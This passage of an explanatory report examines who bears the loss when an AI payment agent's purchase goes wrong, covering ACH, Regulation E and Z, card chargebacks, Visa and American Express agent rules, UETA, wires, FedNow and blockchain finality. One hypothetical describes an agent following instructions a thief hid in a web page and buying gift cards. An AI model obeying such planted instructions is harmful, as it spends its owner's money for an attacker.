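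The sender also has to notify the recipient, and the sender's bank has to cover losses the reversal causes the other bank, according to a summary by Macha, a payments association. When an entire file of payments is wrong, the sender can reverse the whole file, but only within the five days and within 24 hours of discovering the error. A firm whose agent sends payments in batches therefore needs someone ready to act soon after noticing an error.

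After five days, the sender's bank can still ask the receiving bank to return the money. According to Nacha, the receiving bank has had to respond within ten banking days since April 2025, but it can refuse.

Nacha also limits abuse of reversals. For example, a firm's failure to fund the original payment isn't a valid reason to reverse it, and the receiving bank can send an improper reversal back. Willful or reckless violations involving at least 500 entries, or several entries totaling $500,000, can lead to fines of up to $500,000. An agent making 1,000 payments an hour would reach 500 entries in half an hour, so a firm that let software send reversals without checking the reasons would take a considerable risk.

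### Regulation E: liability and the investigation clock

Regulation E gives US consumers further rights over electronic transfers from their bank accounts, including debit card purchases and ACH debits. It doesn't cover business accounts.

For unauthorized transfers, the consumer's share of the loss depends on how quickly they report the problem. eCFR's *Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers*, the government's online text of the rule, sets the following limits:

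- **Within two business days** of learning that someone has lost or stolen the card or login: at most $50.
- **Later than that, but within 60 days** after the bank sends the statement showing the first unauthorized transfer: at most $500.
- **After those 60 days**: no limit on the transfers that happen from then until the report, if the bank can show that an earlier report would have stopped them.

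Reporting late increases a consumer's liability only for transfers that a faster report would have prevented. *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act* (Benton, 2025) gives two examples. In both, a consumer's debit card is stolen on Monday, and the consumer knows it but doesn't report it until Friday. If the thief takes $100 on Tuesday and $600 on Thursday, the consumer owes $500. If the thief takes $600 on Tuesday and $100 on Thursday, the consumer owes only $150, because a report on Wednesday would have stopped only the $100 transfer.

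If the transfer didn't involve a card or other access device, the first two limits don't apply, and the consumer owes nothing for transfers made up to the 60th day after the statement. Carelessness, such as writing a PIN on the card, doesn't raise the consumer's share of the loss, and card networks' policies often reduce that share to zero. Someone else can give the notice on the consumer's behalf, but the bank may ask for proof that the consumer agreed.

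In theory, a long reversal window may make owners slower to check their accounts. The liability tiers counter this by making consumers liable for more when they report late. But the two-day period starts only when the consumer learns of the loss or theft, so until then the 60-day limit is their main reason to check.

Regulation E also requires the consumer to report an error within 60 days after the bank sends the statement (Benton, 2025, *Error Resolution Procedures Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E*). Errors include unauthorized transfers, incorrect transfers and the bank's own bookkeeping mistakes. The bank can't delay its investigation by telling the consumer to contact the merchant or the police first. If the bank can't establish that a disputed transfer was authorized, it must treat the transfer as unauthorized.

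The bank has 10 business days to investigate. It can take up to 45 calendar days if it first credits the consumer with the disputed amount, though it may hold back $50 of that credit if it has reason to believe the transfer was unauthorized. The 45-day limit becomes 90 days for debit card purchases, foreign transfers and new accounts. If the bank finds an error, it must correct the error within one business day. If it finds none, it can take the credit back, but for five business days it must still honor checks that the credit would have covered, without charging overdraft fees.

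A consumer may therefore have the money back within two weeks, even if the investigation lasts three months. Getting it back early matters more than the final deadline to someone who has lost their rent money.

### Sellers get the money early and may have to repay it

These rights let a payer recover money that has already moved, so someone has to be able to repay it. The table shows who usually bears the loss when the payer succeeds.

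| Route | Deadline | Who usually bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Card chargeback | Usually 120 days; up to 540 for some late deliveries | The seller, or the seller's bank if the seller can't pay |
| Regulation Z, unauthorized use | None for the $50 limit | The cardholder up to $50; the card issuer for the rest, unless a chargeback succeeds |
| ACH return of an unauthorized consumer debit | 60 days after settlement | The company that collected the money, or its bank if it can't pay |
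| ACH return of a business debit | Two banking days after settlement | The same |
| ACH reversing entry | Five banking days after settlement | The sender, if the recipient has spent the money |
| Regulation E, unauthorized transfer | 60 days after the statement to avoid open-ended liability | The consumer up to the limits; the bank for the rest, unless a chargeback or return succeeds |

Unlike a hold, a chargeback right leaves the money with the seller, who may have to pay it back months later. This is a form of credit risk. Visa tells merchants that they bear the loss if they can't resolve a dispute, and that their bank must cover it if their account is empty.

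Suppose a furniture shop takes $100,000 in card orders each month and delivers three months later. At any time, customers have paid about $300,000 for furniture they haven't received. If the shop goes bankrupt, its bank may have to repay most of that. Many banks faced this problem during the COVID-19 pandemic, when Visa saw a large increase in disputes over goods and services from bankrupt merchants. A bank can protect itself by checking the shop's finances, charging more or holding back part of each payment. Visa's *Dispute resolution* page for merchants currently advises sellers to ship goods before submitting the transaction, which shortens the period of risk.

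So with card payments, the seller's ability to repay protects an agent's owner, and the seller's bank is responsible if the seller can't repay. A reversing entry on ACH has no such guarantee, so it is much closer to the earlier model, in which the payee may spend the money before the payment is reversed.

### What disputes cost, and who objects

Visa processed 106 million disputes worldwide in 2025, 35% more than in 2019 (Visa, 2026). Visa's *Enhancing Dispute-Resolution Processes* (2024) reported a 47% rise between 2019 and 2023, so if Visa counted disputes the same way both times, the number fell by about 8% between 2023 and 2025.

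*Chargebacks* (2026), which Mastercard sponsored and the research firm Javelin wrote, puts the value of chargebacks in 2025 at $34 billion. Javelin took that figure from a web page it consulted in October 2025, so part of it must be a forecast. Javelin also surveyed 200 large US online and subscription merchants, who reported an average cost of $128 per chargeback ($46 in outside fees and $82 in internal costs), not counting the goods or the payment itself.

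At that price, a chargeback on a mistaken $100 purchase costs the seller more to handle than the purchase was worth. The 120 disputes over one agent's misread price list would cost sellers about $15,000 to handle. Smaller merchants may have different costs, but chargebacks look like a poor way to correct the many small errors an agent could make.

Merchants complain most about "friendly fraud", in which a customer disputes a legitimate purchase. Some customers do this to avoid paying, and others because they don't recognize the charge. Javelin found that 77% of merchants think disputing a charge is too easy. Customers go straight to their bank in 75% of disputes, and almost 90% of disputes end in the customer's favor. Merchants say they resolve three-quarters of cases when customers contact them first, usually by answering a question.

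Javelin infers that disputes could fall by 50% to 60% if every customer contacted the merchant first. This is probably too optimistic, because people who contact a merchant tend to have problems a merchant can fix, such as a late parcel. Someone whose card number was stolen has little reason to call a shop they have never used. Customers' high success rate in disputes is also weak evidence of abuse, because banks have commercial reasons to settle. Many of the banks surveyed saw customers use a card more after winning a dispute, and 20% don't track how many disputes each customer files.

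The card networks have responded by giving merchants more ways to answer disputes. In April 2026 Visa announced tools that help merchants settle complaints before they become formal disputes, and an update to a service that shows purchase details to customers who don't recognize a charge. Visa sells these services, so it has an interest in presenting disputes as a problem that better data can solve. Consumer advocates such as the National Consumer Law Center have generally pushed for wider protection, including for people who were tricked into sending a payment. An individual customer has little leverage over a seller who won't reply, and it is misleading to call a dispute "friendly fraud" when the customer was honestly confused.

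Agents could add to this confusion, because an owner may not recognize a charge from a shop the agent chose and may report it to the bank as fraud. Under Javelin's definition, that would be friendly fraud even if the owner was sincere. A clear receipt from the agent at the time of purchase would prevent some of these disputes and help owners notice real mistakes sooner.

None of these figures measure how often people catch errors in time, because dispute counts, like a firm's own records, leave out errors that nobody noticed. The rule texts cover only what a payer is entitled to, and for cards they are incomplete because Visa leaves proprietary and security details out of its public rulebook. Banks may also refund small amounts as a courtesy when no rule requires it.

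The exponential model gives a rough idea of how much the deadlines could matter. If owners take 30 days on average to notice an error, perhaps because they wait for a statement, they would notice 98% of errors within 120 days, 86% within 60 days, 21% within five banking days (about a week), and only 6% within two days. A consumer disputing a card charge would then rarely miss the deadline, but a business trying to return an ACH debit nearly always would.

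## Rule texts: whether an agent's mistake qualifies for reversal

If only a fifth of errors qualify for a chargeback, owners can recover at most about 20% of what they lost, even if they notice 98% of errors within 120 days, as in the earlier estimate. Lawmakers and card networks wrote most of the rules to cover theft, non-delivery and bank errors. An agent's mistake often fits none of these categories, because the card is valid, its owner gave it to the agent, and the seller delivers what the agent ordered.

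Suppose an owner gives a shopping agent her card and asks it to buy a water filter for her refrigerator for at most $60. (The example is adapted from *The Payment Infrastructure Layer*, an analysis by the law firm FBT Gibbons.) The agent might follow instructions that a thief hid in a web page and buy the thief $400 of gift cards. It might find the right filter but pay $120. It might misread the request and buy a $55 filter that fits a different refrigerator. Or it might buy the right filter for $55, and the owner then finds a spare in a cupboard.

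### Regulation E and the furnished access device

If the owner gave the agent a debit card, her main federal protection is Regulation E's limit on liability for unauthorized transfers. *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, the rule text published online by the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), defines a transfer as unauthorized only if a person other than the consumer initiated it without actual authority and the consumer received no benefit from it.

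However, a transfer doesn't count as unauthorized if the consumer gave the person who made it the "access device", meaning a card, code or other means of getting into the account. Under the official commentary, the consumer is fully liable even if that person, such as a family member or co-worker, exceeds the authority the consumer gave them. If a father lends his son a debit card to buy a $20 pizza and the son spends $300 on shoes, the father can't use Regulation E to get the money back from his bank.

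The exception ends once the consumer tells the bank that this person's transfers are no longer authorized, but the notice protects only against later transfers. An owner whose agent is making one bad payment after another should therefore both call the bank and disconnect the agent. The exception also doesn't cover someone who obtained the access device through fraud or robbery.

*Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a white paper from the Consumer Bankers Association, applies the exception to AI agents and warns that consumers may be liable for their agents' mistakes. Elsewhere it calls the exception's application to AI agents unclear "at best". The association represents US retail banks, which pay less if the exception is broad, so it has an interest in applying it to AI agents. But FBT Gibbons takes much the same view of the wrong filter, reasoning that the purchase may well count as authorized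 because the owner provided the card and set the agent's general task.

### Whether software is a "person"

Regulation E defines a person as a human being or an organization, such as a company or a government agency, so software is not a person. A transfer is unauthorized only if a person other than the consumer initiated it. If no such person initiated the transfer, it was not unauthorized. It then doesn't matter that the bank can't invoke the exception for consumers who furnish their card to another person.

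The rule can be read in two other ways. One treats the agent as a tool, like a web browser, so the owner initiated the payment herself. The other treats the company that runs the agent as the relevant person, so the owner furnished her card to that company and the exception applies. She bears the loss from an ordinary mistake under all three readings, so the uncertainty about software's status probably matters less for such mistakes than it first appears.

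When a thief hijacks an agent, the owner's claim for reversal depends partly on whether the thief obtained her card details. The thief is a person, has no authority, and never received the card from her. If the thief tricked the agent into revealing the details and then used them, the commentary on fraud supports her claim. Her claim is weaker if the thief never had the details and only tricked the agent into paying. The bank could argue that the agent's company initiated the payment with a card she had furnished. She could reply that the thief initiated it, using the agent as a tool. The text of the regulation supports either argument. The bank has the burden of proof, which helps her, but it may try to meet that burden by showing that she connected the agent to her account.

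Credit cards raise a similar problem because Regulation Z's $50 liability limit doesn't cover use by someone with apparent authority, which depends on what the cardholder's conduct leads other people to believe. An owner who lets an agent check out in her name has probably given it apparent authority, even if it breaks a $60 spending limit that the shop couldn't see. The Consumer Bankers Association considers this unsettled too. It cites *Citibank v. Gifesman*, a 2001 Connecticut case in which a cardholder accepted $25 a month to let someone else be a secondary user on his account. He could not claim unauthorized use because he had benefited from the arrangement, even though a third person may have made the charges. A bank might use the same argument against the owner of a hijacked agent, although she would have paid for a service, while he was paid for the use of his credit account.

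### The four cases

The table gives the likely results in the US. No regulator has applied these definitions to AI agents.

| What the agent did | Federal limits on unauthorized payments | Card dispute |
|---|---|---|
| A thief hijacked it and it bought $400 of gift cards | Strong claim if the thief stole the card details; uncertain if the thief only tricked the agent | Fraud |
| It paid $120 against a $60 limit | Probably no protection | No category clearly fits |
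| It bought a filter for the wrong refrigerator | Probably no protection | Only if the seller's description was wrong |
| It bought the right filter and the owner regrets it | No protection | No category fits |

Card disputes add little for the last three cases. *When the First Agent Purchase Gets Disputed*, by TinyFish, a company that builds web agents, reports that neither Visa nor Mastercard has published a dispute code for agent purchases. The owner therefore has to fit her complaint into an existing category. Chargeflow's *AI Agent Chargeback Liability* (2026) predicts that complaints about a wrong item, quantity or price will be filed as goods "not as described". Chargeflow believes the merchant then bears the loss unless the merchant can show that the order matched both the listing and the mandate.

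Chargeflow probably overstates the merchant's risk when the agent misread the request. It sells dispute services to merchants and benefits when they feel at risk. If the listing named the compatible refrigerators and the shop sent the filter the agent ordered, the description was accurate. The owner could still win if the shop doesn't reply in time, or if her bank would rather refund $55 than argue.

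The hijacking case fits the fraud category, and who bears the loss depends on how the agent paid. If it typed the card number into an ordinary checkout, the merchant usually bears the loss. If it paid through a card network's agent program, using a substitute card number called a token, the card issuer typically does.

Online identity checks such as Visa Secure, which shift fraud losses from merchants to issuers, work badly with agents. As FBT Gibbons explains, the issuer's system can examine up to 150 pieces of data about the buyer's device and behavior. An agent connects from a data center and has no typing rhythm, so the system requires further proof, such as a code sent by text message. The agent can't receive the code, so the purchase fails. A merchant that accepts the order without this check also lacks the device and browsing records it would normally use to contest a dispute.

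A program can stop overspending by comparing the price with the limit, but a purchase can satisfy every written limit and still be wrong, as the traveler's non-refundable room was. TinyFish's *The Chargeback Form Has No Box for This* repeats an example from lawyers at Goodwin. An agent books a flight on the right route, under budget and from an approved seller, but the itinerary allows one hour for a connection where the traveler has to clear customs and recheck bags. The seller has done what it promised, and the airline will presumably fly on schedule. The ordinary dispute categories don't cover a connection that the traveler can't make.

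### Visa's rules for agents

Visa introduced a framework for agent payments on April 18, 2026, according to *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026). According to Chargeflow's summary of the rulebook's October 2026 edition, the agent's provider must get the cardholder's consent and check their identity before storing the card or acting on instructions. Every instruction needs an expiry date, and the agent may buy only within the criteria the cardholder set. An order confirmation must stay available for at least 120 days, about as long as the usual chargeback window.

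Rule 4.1.23.10, as quoted by TinyFish, makes the cardholder responsible for whatever the agent's provider does "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction." Taken literally, this includes purchases outside the owner's limits. A provider whose agent paid $120 for the filter broke a Visa rule, but under this clause the owner is still responsible for the payment. Visa can disqualify the provider from its program, but that doesn't refund her $120. The rules set no special procedure for disputing an agent's purchase and don't specify how much weight a bank should give the responsibility clause in an ordinary dispute.

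It is also unclear how far the clause binds her. Visa says its rules govern its client financial institutions, and a cardholder isn't one. The clause would normally apply to her through terms she accepts from her bank or the agent's provider. TinyFish lists an acknowledgment of cardholder responsibility among Visa's requirements. Such terms can't remove federal rights, since the Electronic Fund Transfer Act invalidates waivers and a card agreement can't raise Regulation Z's $50 liability limit. If a court found that a hijacked agent's payment was unauthorized, Visa's clause wouldn't change that finding.

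The clause could matter a good deal when the owner has only a chargeback and no federal right, because a bank that doesn't want to pursue her claim can now cite a network rule as its reason.

Mastercard's public transaction rules don't mention agents, according to FBT Gibbons. Mastercard deals with them through separate programs, such as Agent Pay. A dispute over an agent's purchase on a Mastercard therefore depends on the rules for ordinary purchases. Those rules distinguish payments the cardholder makes from payments a merchant collects with permission the cardholder gave earlier. If an agent buys a filter from a shop its owner has never used, the purchase fits neither category well.

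### American Express's promise to cover agent errors

American Express has taken nearly the opposite approach to Visa. In April 2026 it announced Agent Purchase Protection, which would cover charges that result from an agent's error even when the cardholder had authorized the agent. American Express' *The next generation of commerce* sets out these conditions:

- The card is a US credit card that American Express issued.
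- The agent is registered with American Express and uses its developer kit.
- The agent has sent American Express a record of the intended purchase that the cardholder authenticated.
- The purchase deviates from that record.
- The cardholder has first started a return with the merchant, where possible.

The protection would cover the full price and other reasonable charges that the error caused. It might therefore help pay for a replacement hotel room as well as the original booking, whereas an ordinary refund covers only the booking. American Express may refuse claims that it considers fraudulent or that depend on subjective instructions, such as a request for the "best" product.

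The $120 filter would easily qualify if the record included the $60 limit. The filter for the wrong refrigerator is less certain. It would qualify if the record named the right refrigerator model, because the purchase deviates from the record. But the agent may have misread the request and written down the wrong model, and the owner may have approved the record without noticing. The purchase then matches the record, and she has no claim. Similarly, the flight with the one-hour connection would not qualify unless the record included a minimum connection time, and a purchase the owner merely regrets does not qualify.

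American Express said it would offer the protection "in the future", with full terms to follow. The protection covers only registered agents, and the specification for registering them was still under development when American Express published the first specifications for its developer kit on April 14. In November 2026, Chargeflow was still basing its description of the protection on the April announcement, which doesn't specify whether merchants would bear any of the cost.

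Kubinec (2026), in *American Express releases tools to build AI payments*, asked Luke Gebb, the company's head of innovation, what its promise to cover agents' errors would cost. Gebb replied that agents would improve and that confident customers would bring more business to the network. He also said there had probably been "as many press releases" about agent commerce as transactions. The promise costs little while agents make few purchases, and American Express has reserved the right to change its terms at any time. The company can also make this promise more easily than Visa or Mastercard because it issues many of its own cards and doesn't need thousands of banks to agree.

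### Undoing the contract instead of the payment

A buyer may also be able to cancel the purchase itself and demand the money back from the seller. In most US states, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) covers contracts that people make through software. The 1999 act uses the term "electronic agent" for a program that acts without a person reviewing each step. As the Consumer Bankers Association notes, two such programs can form a contract even if no person knew what the programs were doing. So the owner can't cancel the filter purchase merely because she never saw the order.

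Section 10 of UETA gives individuals a right to undo some errors. Suppose a man ordering chairs types 40 instead of 4 on a furniture shop's automated order page, which gives him no chance to check or correct the order. He can avoid the contract if he promptly tells the shop that he made an error and didn't mean to order 40 chairs, takes reasonable steps to return them, and hasn't used them or otherwise benefited from them. The shop can't remove this right in its terms and conditions.

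The right fits an AI agent's mistake poorly, because it applies when an individual makes an error in dealing with the electronic agent of *another* person. When the owner's own agent picks the wrong filter, the owner didn't make the error, and the agent isn't someone else's. The section would fit her case quite well if she typed the wrong model number into the shop's own AI assistant and it ordered at once. Even then, one confirmation page would usually defeat the claim, because it gives her an opportunity to correct the error.

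Another part of section 10 applies when two parties have agreed on a security procedure for detecting errors in the messages they exchange. If only one party follows the procedure, that party can avoid the effect of an error the procedure would have caught. A shop that agreed to check orders against a signed mandate and then skipped the check might lose a case on this ground. But the section concerns errors in transmission, and an agent that chooses the wrong filter has usually made its mistake before sending anything.

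If neither part applies, UETA leaves the matter to the ordinary law of mistake. US courts rarely excuse a mistake that only one side made, unless the other side caused it or had reason to know of it, or enforcing the contract would be unconscionable. The Consumer Bankers Association gives the example of an agent that buys 500 apples instead of five. A grocer who receives an order for 500 apples from a small apartment might have reason to suspect a mistake, but a shop that sells one filter has no reason to.

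### Consent in the UK and the EU

Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) and the UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017, a payment is authorized only if the payer consented to it, or to a series of payments that includes it, in the form agreed with the bank. The bank must generally refund an unauthorized payment by the end of the next business day, provided the payer reports it without undue delay and within 13 months of the payment. As in the US, the difficulty is deciding whether permission for an agent to shop counts as consent to everything it buys.

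European rules reduce this difficulty by requiring stronger approval before many payments. Banks usually have to check two independent proofs of identity, such as a phone and a fingerprint, and for online payments they have to tie the approval to a particular amount and payee. An agent can't supply its owner's fingerprint, and the payment processor Worldpay notes in *Agentic commerce liability is still being written* that these checks can block an agent's purchases. In July 2026 Visa (2026) announced live agent purchases in Europe in which a passkey, a login credential stored on the user's device, tied the payment to the user's instruction. If the owner has to approve $120 with her fingerprint, she has a chance to notice the overspending before the payment goes through, but if she approves it without looking, she will find it hard to argue later that she didn't consent.

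PSD2 and the UK regulations also give payers eight weeks to request a refund of some payments they did authorize. The right applies when the payee initiated the payment, the authorization didn't specify an exact amount, and the charge was more than the payer could reasonably have expected. It is unclear whether this covers an agent that overspends, because the authorization could be either the agent's submission of an exact price at checkout or the owner's earlier, vaguer instruction.

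Buyers who regret a purchase are much better off in Europe than in the US. Consumers in the UK and the EU can generally withdraw from an online purchase of goods within 14 days of delivery, without giving a reason. The owner of the filter could return it whether the agent had misread her request or she had found a spare, though she might have to pay the return postage. This right is against the seller, so it doesn't depend on the payment rail. It excludes passenger transport and hotel bookings for specific dates, so it wouldn't help the traveler with the non-refundable room. US federal law has no general equivalent for online purchases.

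The European Commission proposed rules specifically for shopping agents on November 11, 2026, as part of its Digital Fairness Act. According to Chargeflow, users would choose when they first use an agent whether to confirm every contract, only those within set limits such as a maximum price, or none. A provider with a conflict of interest would have to disclose it and get the user's confirmation. The European Parliament and the member states still have to agree on a final text. The proposal doesn't specify who bears the loss from a mistaken purchase.

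### What banks, merchants and consumer advocates want

US banks are mostly not asking for new legislation. The Consumer Bankers Association considers immediate government action unlikely and perhaps unnecessary. It suggests private network rules that would bind agent developers as well as banks and merchants. Banks expect customers to call them no matter who is at fault, and they worry that disputes will overwhelm systems built for purchases people make one at a time.

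Merchants object that they may pay for mistakes they had no part in. They also have to keep their overall dispute rates down, because card networks monitor those rates. In an example Chargeflow made up, a shop has disputes on 0.6% of ordinary orders. If agents place 20% of its orders and customers dispute 6% of those, its overall rate rises to 1.68%. Visa's monitoring threshold for larger merchants is 1.5%, although Visa calculates its ratio differently. Nobody has published a dispute rate for agent orders.

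The National Consumer Law Center and the Consumer Federation of America took part in the bankers' symposium, but its white paper doesn't attribute comments to individual participants. Participants as a group doubted that consumers could recover small losses from agent providers through the courts. Suing over a $55 filter costs more than the filter, and many online services' terms require arbitration and bar class actions. This weakens the argument that an owner who has no claim against her bank can instead pursue the company that made the mistake.

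ChatGPT Wallet, the newest large service, leaves this division of responsibility in place. OpenAI launched it on November 13, 2026 for a limited group of US subscribers. According to Chargeflow, users approve each purchase with a biometric check and are asked to approve it again if a key detail changes. Under OpenAI's terms, the company doesn't decide or fund refunds or chargebacks unless the law requires it to.

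An agent may also choose a payment rail with few or none of these rights. To save its owner $2, it could leave her unable to dispute a $400 theft. The Consumer Bankers Association warns that agents looking for lower prices may send payments outside the card networks. Its members earn fees from card payments, so it has a commercial reason to say so, but FBT Gibbons describes the same risk. Its example is x402, a protocol from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase that lets an agent pay a website in stablecoins, which are digital tokens designed to hold a steady value. Payments settle instantly, and neither the buyer nor the seller has a right to reverse them. Some stablecoin issuers can freeze or undo transfers, but they usually do so only when a court or government asks.

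## System design: instant transfers and blockchain finality

Wires, instant transfers and blockchain payments give an agent's owner far fewer ways to undo a mistake than cards do, and their designers intended this. A designer using the name Satoshi Nakamoto introduced Bitcoin in the 2008 paper *Bitcoin*, which begins with an argument for irreversible payments. Nakamoto reasons that reversible payments require someone to mediate disputes, and that the cost of mediation makes small casual payments impractical. Merchants also have to be wary of their customers and ask them for more information than they would otherwise need.

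### Wires and Article 4A

Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that US states have adopted, governs most wire transfers in the US. Its rules for canceling a payment order depend on whether a bank has accepted the order.

Suppose a firm's agent orders a $4,000 wire transfer to a supplier instead of a $400 one. The firm can cancel without anyone's consent until its bank accepts the order, as long as the cancellation reaches the bank in time for it to act and passes the same security checks as a payment order. But banks normally carry out an order shortly after they receive it, so the firm has very little time to cancel.

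Under New York's current *Cancellation and Amendment of Payment Order* (New York State Senate, 2025), an accepted payment order can be cancelled only if the bank that received it agrees or a rule of the payment system allows it. The firm's bank will normally agree only if the next bank in the chain does too, because otherwise it would still owe that bank the money.

Once the supplier's bank has accepted the payment, canceling it requires both the banks' agreement and one of four grounds: the order was unauthorized, it duplicated an earlier one, it went to someone who wasn't entitled to the money, or it was for more than the payee was entitled to. The $4,000 wire fits the fourth ground. A wire for the $540 non-refundable hotel room fits none, because the agent booked the room and the hotel was entitled to its price. A payment system can't add other grounds in its own rules.

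The supplier's bank can still refuse when a ground for cancellation applies. The official comments on the section, reprinted in Justia's *Cancellation and amendment of payment order* (2018), give two likely reasons: the bank may be unable to tell whether the firm's story is true, and it may not want to anger its own customer by taking the money back. If the bank agrees, the firm generally has to cover any resulting loss and legal costs.

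The supplier's bank then has to recover the money from the supplier, but the law of mistake and restitution may let the supplier keep some of it, probably the $400 it was owed. In one of the comments' examples, a bank sends a $1 million payment twice by mistake. If the payer owed the payee $2 million, the payee might be allowed to keep both payments. Similarly, if an agent overpays a supplier to whom its owner owes other money, the supplier might be allowed to keep the overpayment.

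### Instant transfers and requests for return

FedNow, the Federal Reserve's instant payment service, settles each payment separately, at any hour of any day, and the payee can use the money immediately. In the last check before settlement, the payee's bank confirms that it intends to accept the payment. The payer's bank can also set limits on account activity and list accounts that it won't pay. Activity limits might slow an agent that repeatedly pays the same invoice, but they wouldn't catch a single payment of $4,000 instead of $400 if the firm often pays $4,000.

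After settlement, the payer's bank can only ask for the money. The Federal Reserve Banks' *FedNow Service Operating Procedures* (2026) describe how this works:

- The payer's bank should send its return request within 60 days of settlement, unless it is reporting fraud, which has no such limit.
- The payee's bank should answer by midnight Eastern time on the next business day. It can agree, refuse, offer part of the money or say that it is still investigating.
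- If it is investigating, it should give its final answer within 10 business days.

These times are strong recommendations, and the payee's bank can refuse to return the money. If it agrees, it sends the money back as a new payment. If the supplier has already spent $1,000 of the $4,000, this procedure can recover the remaining $3,000, which an ACH reversing entry cannot do.

FedNow moves money every day of the week, but the people who answer return requests work on business days. If an agent pays a stranger's account at 9 p.m. on a Friday and the owner notices within five minutes, the stranger's bank still has until midnight on Monday to answer, and the stranger can withdraw the money on Friday night. The 60 days allowed for making a request therefore overstate how long the money is likely to be recoverable.

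RTP, an older US instant network owned by large banks, and the UK's Faster Payments also complete most transfers in seconds. To recover a payment, the payer's bank has to ask for the money back. UK banks have an agreed procedure for payments sent to the wrong account, but if the recipient claims a right to the money, the payer may have to go to court.

US consumers keep their Regulation E protection against unauthorized transfers even when a payment is final between the banks. The consumer's own bank usually has to fund the refund, because it has no right to take the money back from the other bank. People who approve a payment because a scammer tricked them get no refund under these rules, and an owner whose agent made an ordinary mistake is in much the same position. Vixio's *Fed Issues Final Rule On FedNow Transfers* reports that the Federal Reserve acknowledged that irrevocable payments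 create difficulty and called stronger consumer protection desirable, but advised the industry to look to existing regulations.

### How a Bitcoin payment becomes final

A blockchain has no bank that can declare a payment final. When an agent sends bitcoin, its software broadcasts the payment, and miners compete to add the next block of payments to the chain. A new block appears about every ten minutes. If two versions of the chain exist, the network follows the one that took the most computing work to build, which is normally the longer one. A payment can therefore drop out of the record if someone builds a chain without it that took more work.

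Nakamoto analyzes a payer who deliberately tries to reverse a payment. The payer sends bitcoin to a shop and secretly starts building another version of the chain, in which the same coins go back to the payer. The shop waits until z blocks have followed the payment and then ships the goods. The payer succeeds if the secret chain ever overtakes the public one.

Let q be the attacker's share of the network's computing power and p = 1 − q the share of everyone else. An attacker who is n blocks behind has a (q/p)^n chance of ever catching up. With 10% of the power, q/p is 1/9, so the chance of catching up from six blocks behind is only about two in a million. But the attacker has also been mining in secret while the shop waited. Nakamoto assumes that the number of secret blocks, k, follows a Poisson distribution with an average of λ = zq/p, which is about 0.67 for six blocks. Combining the two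 gives the attacker's chance of success:

P = 1 − Σ (λ^k × e^(−λ) / k!) × (1 − (q/p)^(z−k)), summed over k from 0 to z

For a 10% attacker and six blocks, P is 0.0243%, or about one in 4,100. The secret head start makes the attack more than 100 times as likely to succeed as it would be if the attacker started from scratch, six blocks behind.

Grunspan and Pérez-Marco (2017), in *Double Spend Races*, point out a small error in the formula, which assumes that the public blocks always take the average time to mine. They actually arrive at random, and a slow run gives the attacker more time to mine in secret. Replacing the Poisson distribution with the correct one, a negative binomial, raises the calculated probability of a successful attack in most cases.

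| Blocks the shop waits for | Success of a 10% attacker, Nakamoto | Success of a 10% attacker, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.5% | 20.0% |
| 3 | 1.3% | 1.7% |
| 6 | 0.024% | 0.059% |
| 10 | 0.0001% | 0.0008% |

The corrected risk after six blocks is still only about one in 1,700, but the correction matters more against a stronger attacker. To keep the risk from an attacker with 30% of the computing power below 0.1%, a shop has to wait for 32 blocks, rather than the 24 given by Nakamoto's formula. Grunspan and Pérez-Marco also suggest that a shop consider how long the blocks took, and wait for more if they came slowly.

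In this analysis the payer is the attacker, and the shop waits to protect itself against the payment being reversed. Six blocks take about an hour, but the payer has no right to cancel during that time. An honest owner who wanted to take back her agent's payment would have to do exactly what the attacker does. Even if she controlled a tenth of the network's computing power, she would fail more than 99.9% of the time after six blocks, and an ordinary owner controls practically none.

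### Voting for finality on Ethereum

Ethereum, the second-largest blockchain, replaced mining with voting in 2022. Validators deposit ether, the network's currency, and vote on which blocks belong to the chain. A block becomes final after two successive rounds in which validators with at least two-thirds of the deposits support it. To finalize a conflicting version, validators holding at least a third of the deposits would have to break the voting rules, and the network would destroy their deposits.

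Jones (2026), in *Ethereum's Four-Minute Finality Plan Could Cut Settlement Costs*, puts Ethereum's current time to finality at about 16 minutes. Finality requires two voting rounds of 6.4 minutes each, or 12.8 minutes in total, and a payment made at a random moment waits 3.2 minutes on average for the first round to begin. Researchers want to cut the total to about four minutes by separating the votes on finality from the votes that choose the newest block. A draft of the change was public by October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Ethereum Draft Seeks Faster Finality With Separate Consensus Mechanisms* (2026).

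For *Upgrading Finality 2*, Edgington (2026) interviewed 19 people and organizations to find out who was most affected by the wait. They included payment services and operators of bridges, which move assets between blockchains. Jones expects faster finality to reduce the capital that bridges, exchanges and stablecoin issuers need. These businesses wait to be sure that they have received a transfer. An agent's owner would lose almost nothing if the wait fell from 16 minutes to four, because she can't cancel the payment during the wait anyway. At most, she would have slightly less time to contact a seller that hadn't shipped yet.

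### Replacing a payment that is not yet in a block

A payer can try to cancel a payment only before it enters a block, by broadcasting a second payment that spends the same coins, sends them back to the payer and offers miners a higher fee. Miners will usually choose the one with the higher fee, which makes the first payment invalid. Ethereum allows something similar, because each account numbers its payments and the network accepts only one payment with each number.

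On Bitcoin this leaves about ten minutes on average to react if the agent offered a high enough fee to get into the next block. Blocks arrive at random, so the payment has a 10% chance of being in a block within one minute and a 63% chance within ten. Ethereum adds a block every 12 seconds, which gives a person too little time to read the notification and respond. A monitoring program could react quickly enough, but it would need the key that controls the agent's account, which would also let it make payments of its own.

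### Delays and freezes that can stop a blockchain payment

Some blockchain programs allow time for someone to intervene. A timelock holds an instruction for a set time before carrying it out. An optimistic rollup is a separate blockchain that reports its results to Ethereum and leaves time for others to challenge them. ERC-20R and ERC-721R are proposed token standards that would let a panel of judges reverse transfers. Stablecoin issuers can also usually freeze their coins. The table shows how useful each mechanism would be to an owner who spots a mistake.

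| Mechanism | Who can object | On what proof | If the money has moved on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelock, often a day or two | Whoever holds the canceling key | None | It can't move during the delay; afterwards the timelock gives no help |
| Optimistic rollup, about seven days | Often anyone who checks the rollup's results | Proof that a posted result is wrong | Challenges don't reach valid payments, which recipients can spend at once |
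| ERC-20R and ERC-721R, one to four days | The account that lost the tokens | Evidence that convinces the judges | The program traces the tokens and freezes them in later accounts |
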